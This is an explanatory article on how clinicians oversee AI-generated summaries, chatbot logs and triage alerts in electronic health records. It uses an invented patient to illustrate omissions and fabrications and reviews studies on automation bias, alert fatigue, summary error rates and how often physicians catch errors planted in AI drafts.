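# Human oversight of AI-generated summaries and alerts in electronic health records

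## What clinicians are shown and what they are asked to check

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software where a hospital or clinic keeps patients' notes, test results, prescriptions and messages, and where its clinicians do most of their writing. For most of its history, this software mainly stored and displayed what people typed, with some automatic warnings about doses and drug interactions. Since about 2023, vendors and hospitals have been adding large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that generate text from a prompt. In an EHR, the prompt usually contains parts of a patient's record. The model may then write a summary of the chart, a note of a visit, a reply to a patient's message, or a report on a conversation between the patient and a chatbot. Other AI models in the EHR produce only a score or a label that marks a patient as needing attention.

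Hospitals usually require a clinician to review the output of these tools before anyone acts on it, and they hold that clinician responsible for what follows. The amount of work this takes depends on the output. Reviewing a summary can mean checking a paragraph against a thousand-page chart, while for an alert the clinician may only have to decide whether a red label warrants a phone call.

These tools are already common. Epic (2026), the largest EHR vendor in the United States, reports that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, though that figure counts organisations rather than clinicians and includes billing tools. Clinicians at more than 300 organisations use Epic's AI summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). A survey of individual doctors suggests more modest use. In *More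 than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, O'Reilly (2026) reports that 81% of nearly 1,700 physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association used AI professionally. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which need not involve a patient's record. Some 28% used AI for chart summaries, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients' messages.

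### One patient, three outputs

Joan Pritchard is an invented patient. She is 72, takes the blood thinner apixaban for an irregular heartbeat, and has arthritis in both knees. Three weeks ago, she spent four days in a hospital in another city with a bleeding stomach ulcer. The doctors there told her to stop taking naproxen, the anti-inflammatory she used for her knees, because it can cause ulcers and is especially risky alongside a blood thinner. This morning she has an appointment with her family physician about knee pain. The physician has a few minutes beforehand and opens the clinical dashboard, which lists the day's patients and what is new about each. For Mrs Pritchard, it shows a chart summary, a log of an AI conversation and a triage flag.

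To make the chart summary, the software collects recent notes, the medication list, test results and letters from other hospitals, and sends them to an LLM with instructions to pick out what matters for the visit. The physician sees a short paragraph or list. Epic's version may also suggest topics for the appointment, which according to TechTarget include the reason for the visit and any preventive screening that is due. Mrs Pritchard's summary covers the arthritis, the apixaban and the hospital stay, but leaves out the instruction to stop naproxen.

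That is an omission, a clinically relevant fact in the source that is missing from the AI output. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement that nothing in the source supports, such as "tolerates naproxen well." Either error could lead the physician to renew the prescription, and Mrs Pritchard could bleed again.

To find the omission, the physician would have to open the other hospital's discharge letter, because the summary is coherent without the missing fact and reading it more slowly would not help. This is awkward to ask, since much of the summary's appeal is that it spares clinicians that search. Epic surveyed users of visit summaries that draw on outside organisations' notes, and 68% said the summaries showed them new information they would not otherwise have found, Fierce Healthcare reported. If so, many of those users were not finding the information by opening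 the outside notes themselves, and they are poorly placed to notice when a summary leaves something out.

Sometimes a summary lacks a fact because the model never received it. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, asked clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London to rate summaries of the symptoms, medications, weight, vital signs, mood and journal entries that patients had entered in an app. The clinicians read each summary and then went through the patient's data by hand. They rated most summaries well but marked some down sharply for dosing errors. The developers found that the model had never had access to the medication information the raters expected. Other summaries scored poorly as out of date because nothing on the screen showed which period the data covered. Clinicians need to know what data went into a summary to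 check it against the right material.

The conversation log comes from a chatbot in the patient portal, the website where patients see their results and write to the clinic. Epic sells such a chatbot under the name Emmie. The inputs are the patient's own words and, in some products, parts of their record. The physician sees a transcript, a digest of it, or both. The evening before her visit, Mrs Pritchard answered the chatbot's questions about why she was coming in. She typed mostly about her knees, but near the end she added that her stools had been black since Sunday, which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. The chatbot replied that iron tablets often turn stools black, which is true, and she does take iron. The digest on the dashboard lists "knee pain, tiredness, questions about iron tablets" and leaves out the black stools.

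Here the physician has to check whether the digest matches the transcript. The physician also has to check whether the chatbot asked the question a nurse would have asked next and whether its reply falsely reassured the patient, because a faithful digest of a poor conversation would still mislead. By morning Mrs Pritchard has already read the reply about iron tablets, and if it persuaded her not to ring the clinic overnight, a review at nine o'clock is too late to change that.

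The triage flag is the smallest of the three outputs on the screen. It is a coloured label beside the patient's name, perhaps with a score or a line of reasons. It may come from an LLM that sorts patients' messages by urgency, or from a predictive model that turns laboratory results, vital signs and past admissions into a risk score. Hospitals were using predictive models before chatbots arrived. In a survey by ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI in their EHR in 2024.

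A physician has a fair chance of noticing a false alarm, but not a missed warning. If the label marks Mrs Pritchard as urgent when she is well, the physician can look at her and see that it is wrong. This takes a few minutes and may delay care for someone sicker. Suppose instead that her latest blood count, taken at the other hospital, shows a fall that points to bleeding, but the predictive model uses only local results. Her label stays green, so the dashboard gives the physician no reason to look again, and the physician could easily mistake the green label for a finding that she is fine.

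### Three forms of oversight

The most familiar kind of oversight is checking each output before it takes effect. In a typical example from Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, Epic's software drafts a plain-language note to the patient while a clinician goes through test results, and the clinician can review, edit and personalise it. A draft is AI text that a clinician is expected to review before anyone files, sends or acts on it. Sign-off is the recorded act of accepting responsibility for the result. For a letter or a visit note, sign-off happens at a definite moment, when someone presses a button.

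Clinicians normally check chart summaries this way too, but usually without the button, because nobody files or sends the summary. It shapes the physician's picture of the patient as she reads it, so the check consists of whatever she decides to look up. For a conversation log, the safeguard is a clinician's review before any further medical advice goes to the patient. That protects the patient from what the clinic might send next, but not from what the chatbot has already sent.

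When the software delivers a flag to a particular clinician, the flag becomes an alert. An interruptive alert is one that she must view or dismiss before she can carry on working. Alerts contain hardly any text to verify. The clinician instead has to decide whether this patient needs something now, often while caring for someone else, and the usual evidence of oversight is a click.

Audits check the system as a whole. A hospital committee or analytics team collects many outputs, compares them with what happened to the patients, and decides whether the tool should stay on. Audits can cover summaries, conversations and flags, and they can reveal failures that no one at the bedside could see. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes the case of Epic's sepsis model, which was meant to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds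 of US hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, was 12%. A nurse who saw these alerts one patient at a time could tell when one was false, but had no way to count the patients the model had missed.

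Checking each output and auditing the system are therefore poor substitutes for each other. An audit next month comes too late to help with Mrs Pritchard's naproxen, and even a careful physician cannot tell from her own patients how often a model misses bleeding. Hospitals seem to accept this in principle more than they practise it. Most hospitals in the ASTP survey had evaluated predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch, but fewer had done so for all or most of their models.

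### Automation bias

The first two forms of oversight depend on a person paying attention, and psychologists studied how automation changes attention long before LLMs existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. The idea comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots using airline-style cockpit automation in simulated flights, and described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

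It produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not mention it. An error of omission by a clinician is different from an omission in an AI summary, which is a gap in the text, but the gap can cause the error. If the physician overlooks the naproxen warning because the summary left it out, she has made an error of omission.

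In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 undergraduates working on a simplified flight simulator. The students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

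Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Only one student followed none. The aided group still did better overall, with about 89% correct responses against 84%. The aid therefore helped on average but did harm when it failed, which is a large part of why automation bias is hard to see in everyday use. The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, but underrating it did not lead them to check it.

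The pattern seen in students at a simulator has also turned up in medicine. In *Automation bias*, an early systematic review with a focus on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) narrowed nearly 14,000 papers to 74. They identified workload, task complexity, time pressure, and the user's experience and trust in the system as influences on the bias, all of which are present in a clinic running late.

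Two more recent experiments in breast imaging, both described by Sánchez, show the two errors separately. When 27 radiologists saw wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% even among the very experienced readers. In the other experiment, ten screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to mark. They caught a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Both experiments used far more AI errors than a working system would produce, so the sizes of these drops are weak evidence about ordinary practice, but the experiments are stronger evidence that experienced specialists are susceptible.

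Clinicians adopt tools that generate text in order to save effort, but AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that saving effort may mean reviewing the output less carefully. Checking every line of a summary against the patient's chart would take a physician longer than working without the summary.

### Alert fatigue, and why one clinician can have both

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts after they have seen many that are false, irrelevant or repeated. PSNet's patient safety primer *Alert Fatigue* (2019) cites a count of 187 warnings per patient per day in one academic hospital's intensive care units. Most alerts of this kind have no clinical consequence, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them, but they may then ignore the serious ones as well.

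A high dismissal rate does not prove alert fatigue, because ignoring an alert can be the right decision. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that set out a way to measure fatigue. They recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that standard, a physician who used to act on important drug warnings and no longer does may well be fatigued, while one who has always dismissed useless warnings is not.

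Automation bias is accepting AI output too readily, and alert fatigue is responding too little to alerts. Neither requires a clinician to be credulous or jaded by temperament, since both can grow out of the same sensible habit of focusing attention where it has been useful before. Guidance from Health Education England, then the training body for England's health service, lists both problems along with aversion bias, which is scepticism towards AI despite strong evidence that it performs well. Aversion bias, unlike the other two, may depend on temperament or seniority.

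Suppose that one chart summary in fifty contains a serious error. A physician who checks every summary against the source documents will find nothing wrong forty-nine times out of fifty, and will gradually stop checking. Now suppose that she also receives alerts with the sepsis model's positive predictive value of 12%. Twenty-two of every twenty-five alerts are false, so she gradually stops reacting to them. She is usually right to trust the summaries and distrust the alerts, but she will miss the error in the one summary in fifty that has one and ignore the three alerts in twenty-five that are real.

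A physician can wrongly dismiss a flag and wrongly trust a summary within a minute. Mrs Pritchard's physician dismisses a correct flag because the last dozen needed no action, then reads the summary, finds it as sensible as usual, and mistakenly renews the naproxen. Telling the physician to be more sceptical of AI might prevent the second mistake but make the first more likely.

Alert fatigue and over-reliance can occur with the same tool. Prescribing software is a well-known source of alert fatigue, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) studied over-reliance on it. A doctor may click past nearly every drug interaction warning and still assume that a combination is safe when no warning appears.

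## How AI summaries are made and what errors they contain

The naproxen warning could have dropped out of Mrs Pritchard's summary at several stages. The software picks records from the chart, cuts them to a length the model can take, and has the model write a draft. More carefully designed systems then check the draft and attach citations. Each stage tends to produce its own kind of error, and the physician sees only the finished summary.

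Stanford researchers built MedAgentBrief, one of the more carefully designed systems, to write the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during a patient's stay. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer et al., 2025) describes how it works, and Stanford later tried it on a working ward.

### Choosing records and making them fit

MedAgentBrief reads the admission note and daily progress notes from a single hospital stay. Its input excludes letters from other hospitals and undocumented phone calls. In the 30 cases that Grolleau and colleagues used for testing, patients had a median of 12 progress notes.

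Emergency physicians need to look further back because they have usually never met the patient. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write "one-liners", the single sentences that open emergency physicians' notes. The researchers offered the model up to seven documents from the patient's last hospital admission, one of each type, and it selected those that seemed relevant to the patient's main complaint, about half on average. The choices look sensible, since the model always selected the heart tracing for chest pain and never for back pain. But the summary can't include facts that appear only in a skipped document or an earlier admission.

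Some facts that belong in a discharge summary are not in the earlier notes. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split the discharge summaries that doctors had written for 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 separate facts. They used an AI fact-checking model to look for each fact in the earlier notes, and it found support for only 18.8%. The rest may be decisions the doctor made on the last day, things the patient said, follow-up plans, or conclusions drawn from several notes. A model that reads only the notes cannot supply an unrecorded decision without making it up, so the clinician who reviews its draft also has to add what is missing.

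The chosen records must then fit into the model's input. A UCLA Health trial record carried by Syfrah describes a tool that summarises recent notes, or notes the clinician picks, up to a limit of 24,000 characters (roughly 4,000 words) or 30 notes. The documents that Golchini and colleagues made available to their model averaged 5,598 words per patient from a single admission, so a tool with UCLA's limit would have had to leave some out. If it keeps the newest notes, it will tend to lose old facts that still matter, such as a drug reaction ten years ago.

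Kahl and colleagues collected ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries written by a tool inside the EHR, and 27 of the comments were about limits on how much text the tool could accept. Newer models accept far more text, but the UCLA limit came from the EHR, so a better model would not remove it.

### Writing the draft

The simplest method is to give the model all the notes at once and ask for a summary. MedAgentBrief instead writes a first draft from only the admission note and the final progress note. It then goes through the remaining notes in date order, prompting the model to work the important information from each into the draft and tag each new statement with its source note.

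Errors about timing are common at this stage. When Golchini and colleagues first prompted GPT-4o without any examples, it repeatedly presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and old test results as results from the current visit. The first mistake could lead to needless tests, and the second could reassure a physician with a normal result from last year. The researchers then added three similar cases to the prompt, each with a sentence written by a physician, and the mistakes became much less common but did not stop.

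Going through the notes in order probably helps the model get dates right, but it revises its draft about a dozen times for a typical patient, and each revision may drop or make vague a detail that was correct before. Grolleau and colleagues describe a patient who had switched from one anticlotting drug, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban. The summary presented this as simply starting apixaban. Even when every drug name in such a sentence is correct, the next doctor may not learn that the patient was already on treatment or why the drug was changed.

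To measure the effect of the extra steps, the Stanford researchers had senior physicians pick three facts about each of the 30 patients that a good summary must include. Ten AI models then voted on whether each fact was present, and the results matched those of a seven-physician panel at least as well as a typical single physician's did. GPT-4o included 48% of the key facts with one prompt and 65% with the MedAgentBrief steps. Every model they tested improved with the extra steps, though the summaries cost more and took longer.

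About a third of the key facts, which physicians had chosen as essential, were still missing. Some of them may never have been available to the model. The physicians picked them from discharge summaries that doctors had written, and if those summaries resembled the ones Dua and colleagues analyzed, part of their content had no source in the earlier notes.

### Checking the draft

In the last stage of MedAgentBrief, the model rereads the summary and deals with claims that the notes do not support. The software then turns the tags into links to the source notes, so a clinician can look up where a statement came from. A link can also be wrong, for example by leading to a note that mentions pneumonia without confirming it.

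The check looks for support in the notes for each statement in the summary, which is a reasonable way to catch fabrications. It does little to catch omissions, because a missing fact is not among the statements it checks. Software could also check whether facts in the notes appear in the summary, but it would need a way to decide which of several hundred facts belong in the summary. Grolleau and colleagues had physicians choose the three facts for their test, but nobody does that for each patient on an ordinary ward.

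### Notes from recorded visits

An AI scribe drafts a visit note from a recording of the conversation. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording and estimates who was speaking, and an LLM then sorts the content into the usual sections of a medical note. Errors can occur before the LLM processes the transcript. "Fifteen milligrams" can become "fifty", the "no" in "no chest pain" can disappear, and a daughter's remark about her own headaches can end up among her mother's symptoms.

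Much of an examination is also silent. If Mrs Pritchard's physician presses on her abdomen and says only "Does that hurt?", the recording contains no finding. The model may leave the finding out, or it may write "abdomen soft and non-tender" because notes usually contain such a line, and this would be a fabrication even if it happened to be true.

HealthDay (2026) reports a test of AI scribes in the Veterans Health Administration, the health system for US military veterans. Researchers recorded five standardised primary care cases and had 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers write notes from the audio. Thirty raters scored the notes out of 50 without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. For acute low back pain, they averaged 43.8, compared with 20.3 for the AI notes. The gap was widest on thoroughness, where omissions would be expected to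 lower the score.

These are poor results for products that hospitals buy to save doctors work. But the averages cover eleven tools and are a weak guide to any one of them. The human note-takers also had a recording and only one task, unlike a physician writing notes at the end of a clinic.

### How often each error occurs

Stanford tried MedAgentBrief on one medical ward from August to October 2025. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 attending physicians used it over ten weeks, and it ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each night the system wrote a new version of the hospital course for each patient on the ward and emailed it to their physicians, who could edit it for the discharge summary or ignore it. It produced 1,274 drafts over 384 discharges, and physicians used AI text in 219 (57%) of the discharge summaries.

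They also gave safety feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies (statements that get something in the record wrong) in 20 and fabrications in two. They judged that 88 drafts had no potential for harm even if left unedited. Most of the other 12 seemed unlikely to cause even mild harm. One seemed likely to cause moderate harm, and none seemed likely to cause severe harm.

These figures are encouraging, but the physicians chose which drafts to comment on. They gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they did not use. If physicians left some drafts unused because the drafts were bad, most of the bad ones are missing from the sample.

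Among the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five spent less time on discharge summaries, by up to 2.9 minutes each, and two spent more. The overall difference was not statistically significant. Emailing the drafts may have reduced the time saved, since the physicians wrote the final discharge summary in the EHR. Stanford University (2026) also reported that the average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was statistically significant, but only ten physicians answered both surveys and there was no comparison ward. Their ratings of mental workload did not change significantly. Starting from a draft may make the job less tiring even when it takes as long, but this pilot was too small to establish that.

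*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), compared narratives written by physicians and by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for the same 100 hospital stays. Two hospital doctors reviewed each case, checking both narratives against the notes without knowing which was which. They found an average of 2.91 errors in each AI narrative and 1.82 in each physician narrative. Omissions made up most of the gap, averaging 1.75 in the AI narratives and 0.86 in the physicians'. Fabrications were slightly more common in the physicians' narratives, at 0.31 against 0.23 for the AI, though that difference could easily be chance. Physicians may also have included true information that was missing from the notes, which reviewers would have had to count as fabrication.

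The UCSF reviewers found an average of more than one omission per AI narrative, while the Stanford physicians reported omissions in only a quarter of their summaries. Stanford used a newer model and a more elaborate process, so its summaries may well have been better. But the UCSF reviewers would also be expected to find more errors, because they had trained for the task and were searching the notes for them, whereas the Stanford physicians were filling in a feedback form during a working day.

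The definition of an error matters as much. Dua and colleagues found that roughly a third of the facts in AI summaries had no identified support in the notes, which looks far worse than Stanford's 2%. Their grader accepted only direct support, so it would have counted sensible inferences as unsupported, along with fabrications. They also used older open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3.

The most common type of error varies less between studies than the error rates do. Omissions outnumbered fabrications at Stanford and UCSF, and by 46 to 5 in the comments that Kahl and colleagues collected. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a similar pattern at a Dutch academic hospital that used a tool built into its EHR. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries and rated the AI versions as equally correct and more concise, but less complete.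 Shorter text has room for fewer facts, so some of the omissions result from the brevity that clinicians like.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Suppose that these are the main points in the notes from Mrs Pritchard's four days in the other hospital:

- **Monday:** Black stools for two days. Takes apixaban and naproxen. Chest X-ray has a faint shadow, possibly early pneumonia.
- **Tuesday:** Endoscopy found a bleeding stomach ulcer; bleeding stopped. Biopsies sent to the laboratory. Apixaban on hold.
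- **Wednesday:** No fever or cough. Repeat X-ray clear. No antibiotics.
- **Thursday:** Home today. Restart apixaban on Saturday. No more naproxen. Family physician to follow up biopsy result.

An AI model turns them into this summary:

> Mrs Pritchard, 72, came to hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer, and endoscopic treatment stopped the bleeding. She also had pneumonia. She has had ulcers before. The team paused apixaban, to restart after discharge. She went home on Thursday.

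The summary reads well but has at least four errors. The earlier ulcers are fabricated. It includes pneumonia, which the doctors had suspected but no longer did by Wednesday. It omits the outstanding biopsy and the instruction about naproxen.

Her family physician has a fair chance of catching the first two errors. To check "She has had ulcers before", the physician can search the chart or ask Mrs Pritchard, and a look at the X-ray reports is enough to check the pneumonia. Nothing in the summary would prompt the physician to look for the naproxen or the biopsy, so finding them would mean going back to the notes. Four short notes take a minute to read, but the emergency patients' notes averaged 5,598 words.

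The two missing facts are also the ones whose omission is most likely to hurt her. Naproxen is dangerous for her, and a biopsy of a stomach ulcer sometimes shows cancer. The UCSF results have the same pattern. Reviewers scored six errors in the AI narratives as capable of causing permanent harm or worse, and five were omissions. All five such errors in the physicians' narratives were also omissions.

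Fabrications can also be hard to spot, especially when the model invents only part of a statement. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, describes a patient whose doctor had raised the dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The AI summary gave worsening diabetes as the reason. In fact, the patient had tolerated the starting dose well, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. A reader who checked the chart would have found the dose change and might not have checked the reason for it.

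Some readers are also more likely than others to notice an omission. A doctor who treated Mrs Pritchard all week would probably remember the naproxen, and might notice that it was missing from the summary without opening any notes. A doctor who took over the ward that morning would not notice, and neither would the family physician who receives the summary in another city.

### Summaries that match the chart and are still wrong

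Even a careful comparison with the source notes misses some errors, because the notes themselves contain them. Hospital notes include many suspected diagnoses that doctors later drop, and the early notes often stay unchanged. In the emergency department study, one patient's notes raised the possibility of a blood clot in a vein of the brain, but the final MRI scan did not appear to show one. Both the AI and the physician wrote that the patient had had the clot.

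A citation might not have helped there, because it could have led to an early note that does mention the clot, and a hurried reader might have taken that as confirmation. An automated check for unsupported claims could pass the sentence for the same reason. The later scan report contradicts the sentence, so the check has to find that report and give it more weight than the early note.

Copying makes this worse. Doctors often paste yesterday's note into today's and edit it. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a report on a pilot at NYU Langone in New York, mentions leaving copied passages unedited as one of the habits that degrade notes. If "possible pneumonia" appears in five consecutive notes because nobody deleted it, a model may well treat it as an established and important part of the stay. Grolleau and colleagues tested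 summaries against facts that physicians had picked because the record itself can be out of date.

A model instructed to be brief may also cut phrases that express doubt, such as "possible", "cannot exclude" and "if the scan is clear". Readers can easily miss the omission because a definite statement looks more useful than a hedged one. If a summary presents Mrs Pritchard's possible pneumonia as definite, a clinician may attribute her next cough to it or order a follow-up X-ray that she does not need.

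Emphasis is harder still to check, because it can be wrong even when every statement is true. Golchini and colleagues found that the AI's sentences tended to include more and use more neutral wording, while physicians' sentences did more to connect the patient's history with the present complaint. One reviewer preferred a physician's version because it mentioned unstable vital signs, which would have made the reviewer see the patient sooner. Another valued the mention of drug-resistant bacteria in a patient's urine because it was relevant to the cause of the abdominal pain. A busy reader may miss facts like these if a summary puts them in the middle of a list of old diagnoses.

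Models and doctors include different facts in their summaries. In the study by Dua and colleagues, Llama's summaries covered only 2,091 of the 6,301 facts available in the notes that physicians had included. They also contained 3,574 facts from the notes that the physicians had left out. Some of these additions may have been useful, and the physicians' choices were not necessarily right. But a clinician who uses such a summary relies on the model to select the important facts as well as to report them accurately.

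### Why studies disagree about who writes better

Comparisons of AI summaries with clinicians' writing have produced mixed results. At Stony Brook University Hospital in New York, reviewers preferred the AI's discharge summaries in 95% of 60 hospital stays, according to Head Topics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook* (2026). In the emergency department study, reviewers preferred the AI's sentence in 50 of 99 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. The UCSF reviewers had no clear preference. In the Veterans Health Administration, the human notes did better in every comparison.

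The results differ partly because the AI was compared with different kinds of human writing. At UCSF and in the emergency department, doctors had written the comparison documents during ordinary work, with interruptions and other patients waiting. In the veterans' study, people wrote the notes specifically for the study. The same AI can do better than the first group and worse than the second. For a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, the comparison with ordinary work is probably more relevant, as long as the documents come from doctors like its own.

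The length of the stay matters too. The Stony Brook patients had spent between 7 and 21 days in hospital, long enough to produce more notes than a tired doctor is likely to reread. The UCSF researchers chose stays of three to six days and excluded those with the most text, because the model they had planned to use could not process that much. They may have left out the cases where AI could help most. Clinicians at Stony Brook also helped design the summaries around what the next doctor would need, and the reviewers included family doctors.

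Raters can only judge a summary against the material they have. In the emergency department study by Golchini and colleagues, the physicians had met their patients and the AI had not, but the reviewers saw only the old notes, so anything a physician included from the bedside conversation could look like an unsupported claim. The researchers removed 12 cases in which the physician's sentence was about a different complaint from the one the AI had received, but they still describe the AI's advantage as a likely upper bound. Using a physician's version as the standard creates the opposite bias, because the AI is marked down for omitting facts it was not given.

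The age of the model explains less of the variation in results than one might expect. An earlier Stony Brook study, *Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation via Large Language Models* (2024), found that GPT-4o's summaries beat human ones on quality and readability and matched them on factual accuracy and completeness. But in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI-written notes for passing a patient from one team to another scored below physicians' notes on correctness (4.52 against 4.90 out of 5) and patient safety (4.06 against 4.50). GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well behind the models available at the end of 2026, so a tool that uses a current model probably has lower error rates than these studies found. Omissions may be slower to improve than fabrications, because some occur when the model never receives the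 relevant records.

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, developed a rating form specifically for AI summaries because existing forms often did not suit them. Most of these studies used their own questions, however, so scores for "completeness" can measure quite different things. When Ahmad and colleagues had an automated grader score their cancer summaries, some got low marks for completeness, mainly because the patient's name did not appear after the first sentence.

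Preference is a poor guide to accuracy. Reviewers in the UCSF study rated the two kinds of narrative similarly for overall quality, although the AI narratives contained 60% more errors. They found the AI narratives more concise and coherent, which may have made up for some of what was missing.

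## How often clinicians catch errors in AI drafts

Hospitals rely on clinicians to correct the errors in AI drafts before anyone acts on them. How well this works depends on the detection rate, the share of errors that the reviewing clinician notices and corrects. This rate is hard to measure on a working ward because the errors that clinicians miss usually go unrecorded. Researchers can instead plant known errors in drafts, give the drafts to clinicians to review, and check which errors remain.

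### Planted errors in replies to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' portal messages. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 messages with AI-generated replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers then checked the final versions for the errors.

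On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. For each of the four drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, so the high average is not due to one unusually difficult error. Only one physician addressed the errors in all four.

Biro and colleagues also found that physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since the physicians missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, they must have edited many of the rest without fixing the error. They might have made the greeting friendlier or cut a paragraph but left a wrong dose in place. A hospital that treats an edited draft as proof of careful review would count these drafts as successful reviews.

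About 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. A physician who has not noticed an error has no reason to trust the drafts less, so a hospital cannot learn how well its clinicians are checking by asking them whether they trust the tool.

The test was small and used simulated cases. The physicians may have taken less care than usual because no real patient would read the replies, or more care because they knew that researchers would. The test also did not compare these replies with ones the physicians wrote themselves, which would have contained some errors too. The result is good evidence that review misses many errors, but it does not show that patients get worse replies than before.

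The detection rate must also depend on the kind of error. Suppose a patient asks through the portal whether she can take naproxen again, and the draft reply says she can if she takes it with food. Her physician might catch this from general medical knowledge. If the draft instead tells her that her stomach biopsy was normal when the result has not arrived, the statement is plausible, and the physician would have to look for the result to discover the error. Four planted errors are too few to cover the range of errors a draft could contain.

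### Less editing and more inaccuracies at NYU Langone

A pilot at NYU Langone tested how doctors edit longer documents with no planted errors. The researchers obtained two hospital courses for each of 100 admissions, one written by the patient's own doctors and one by a tool in the EHR that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions without knowing which was which. The researchers gave them 10 minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each version, to imitate the pressure of ordinary work.

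*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that residents changed 31.5% of the text in AI-written hospital course summaries and 44.8% in doctors' summaries. The researchers also used a language model trained on clinical notes to estimate how much the edits changed the meaning. By that estimate, the edits changed the meaning of the AI summaries about half as much as that of the doctors' summaries.

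Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions, again without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. They rated the AI-based versions more complete. On accuracy, they saw no difference in 129 of 200 comparisons, preferred the version a doctor had originally written in 52, and preferred the AI-based version in 19. Most of the differences were slight, and the physicians attributed many to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

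Part of the problem was that the tool used older models, which could not process a whole admission's notes at once. The software instead summarised the notes and then summarised the summaries, which often muddled the timing of events. Newer models accept longer inputs and do not need this step.

The residents may have edited the AI drafts less because those drafts needed less work, which would fit their higher scores for completeness. They may also have let more errors through, probably because the AI drafts looked finished. An editor more or less has to return to the record to rewrite a doctor's rough or patchy paragraph, but can accept a smooth one after a few changes to the wording. Deference to AI probably wasn't the reason, because nobody had told the residents which versions were AI-generated.

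The pilot cannot settle this because nobody counted the errors before the residents began. The AI drafts may have started with more errors, and the residents may have caught the same share in both kinds of draft. The difference in accuracy was also only about one point on a scale from −10 to 10, and two attending physicians rating the same pair gave identical scores less than half the time. Even so, the result is a reason not to use the amount of editing as a measure of quality.

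### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Unlike the NYU residents, physicians in a randomised trial in Pakistan knew when they were reading AI text. They had also completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

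Half of the physicians received suggestions without errors, while the other half received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Other physicians, who didn't know which group had written each answer, then scored the answers on the diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed-advice group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These figures cover all six cases, but only three included wrong advice. If the harm came only from those three, the gap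 on them was about twice as large.

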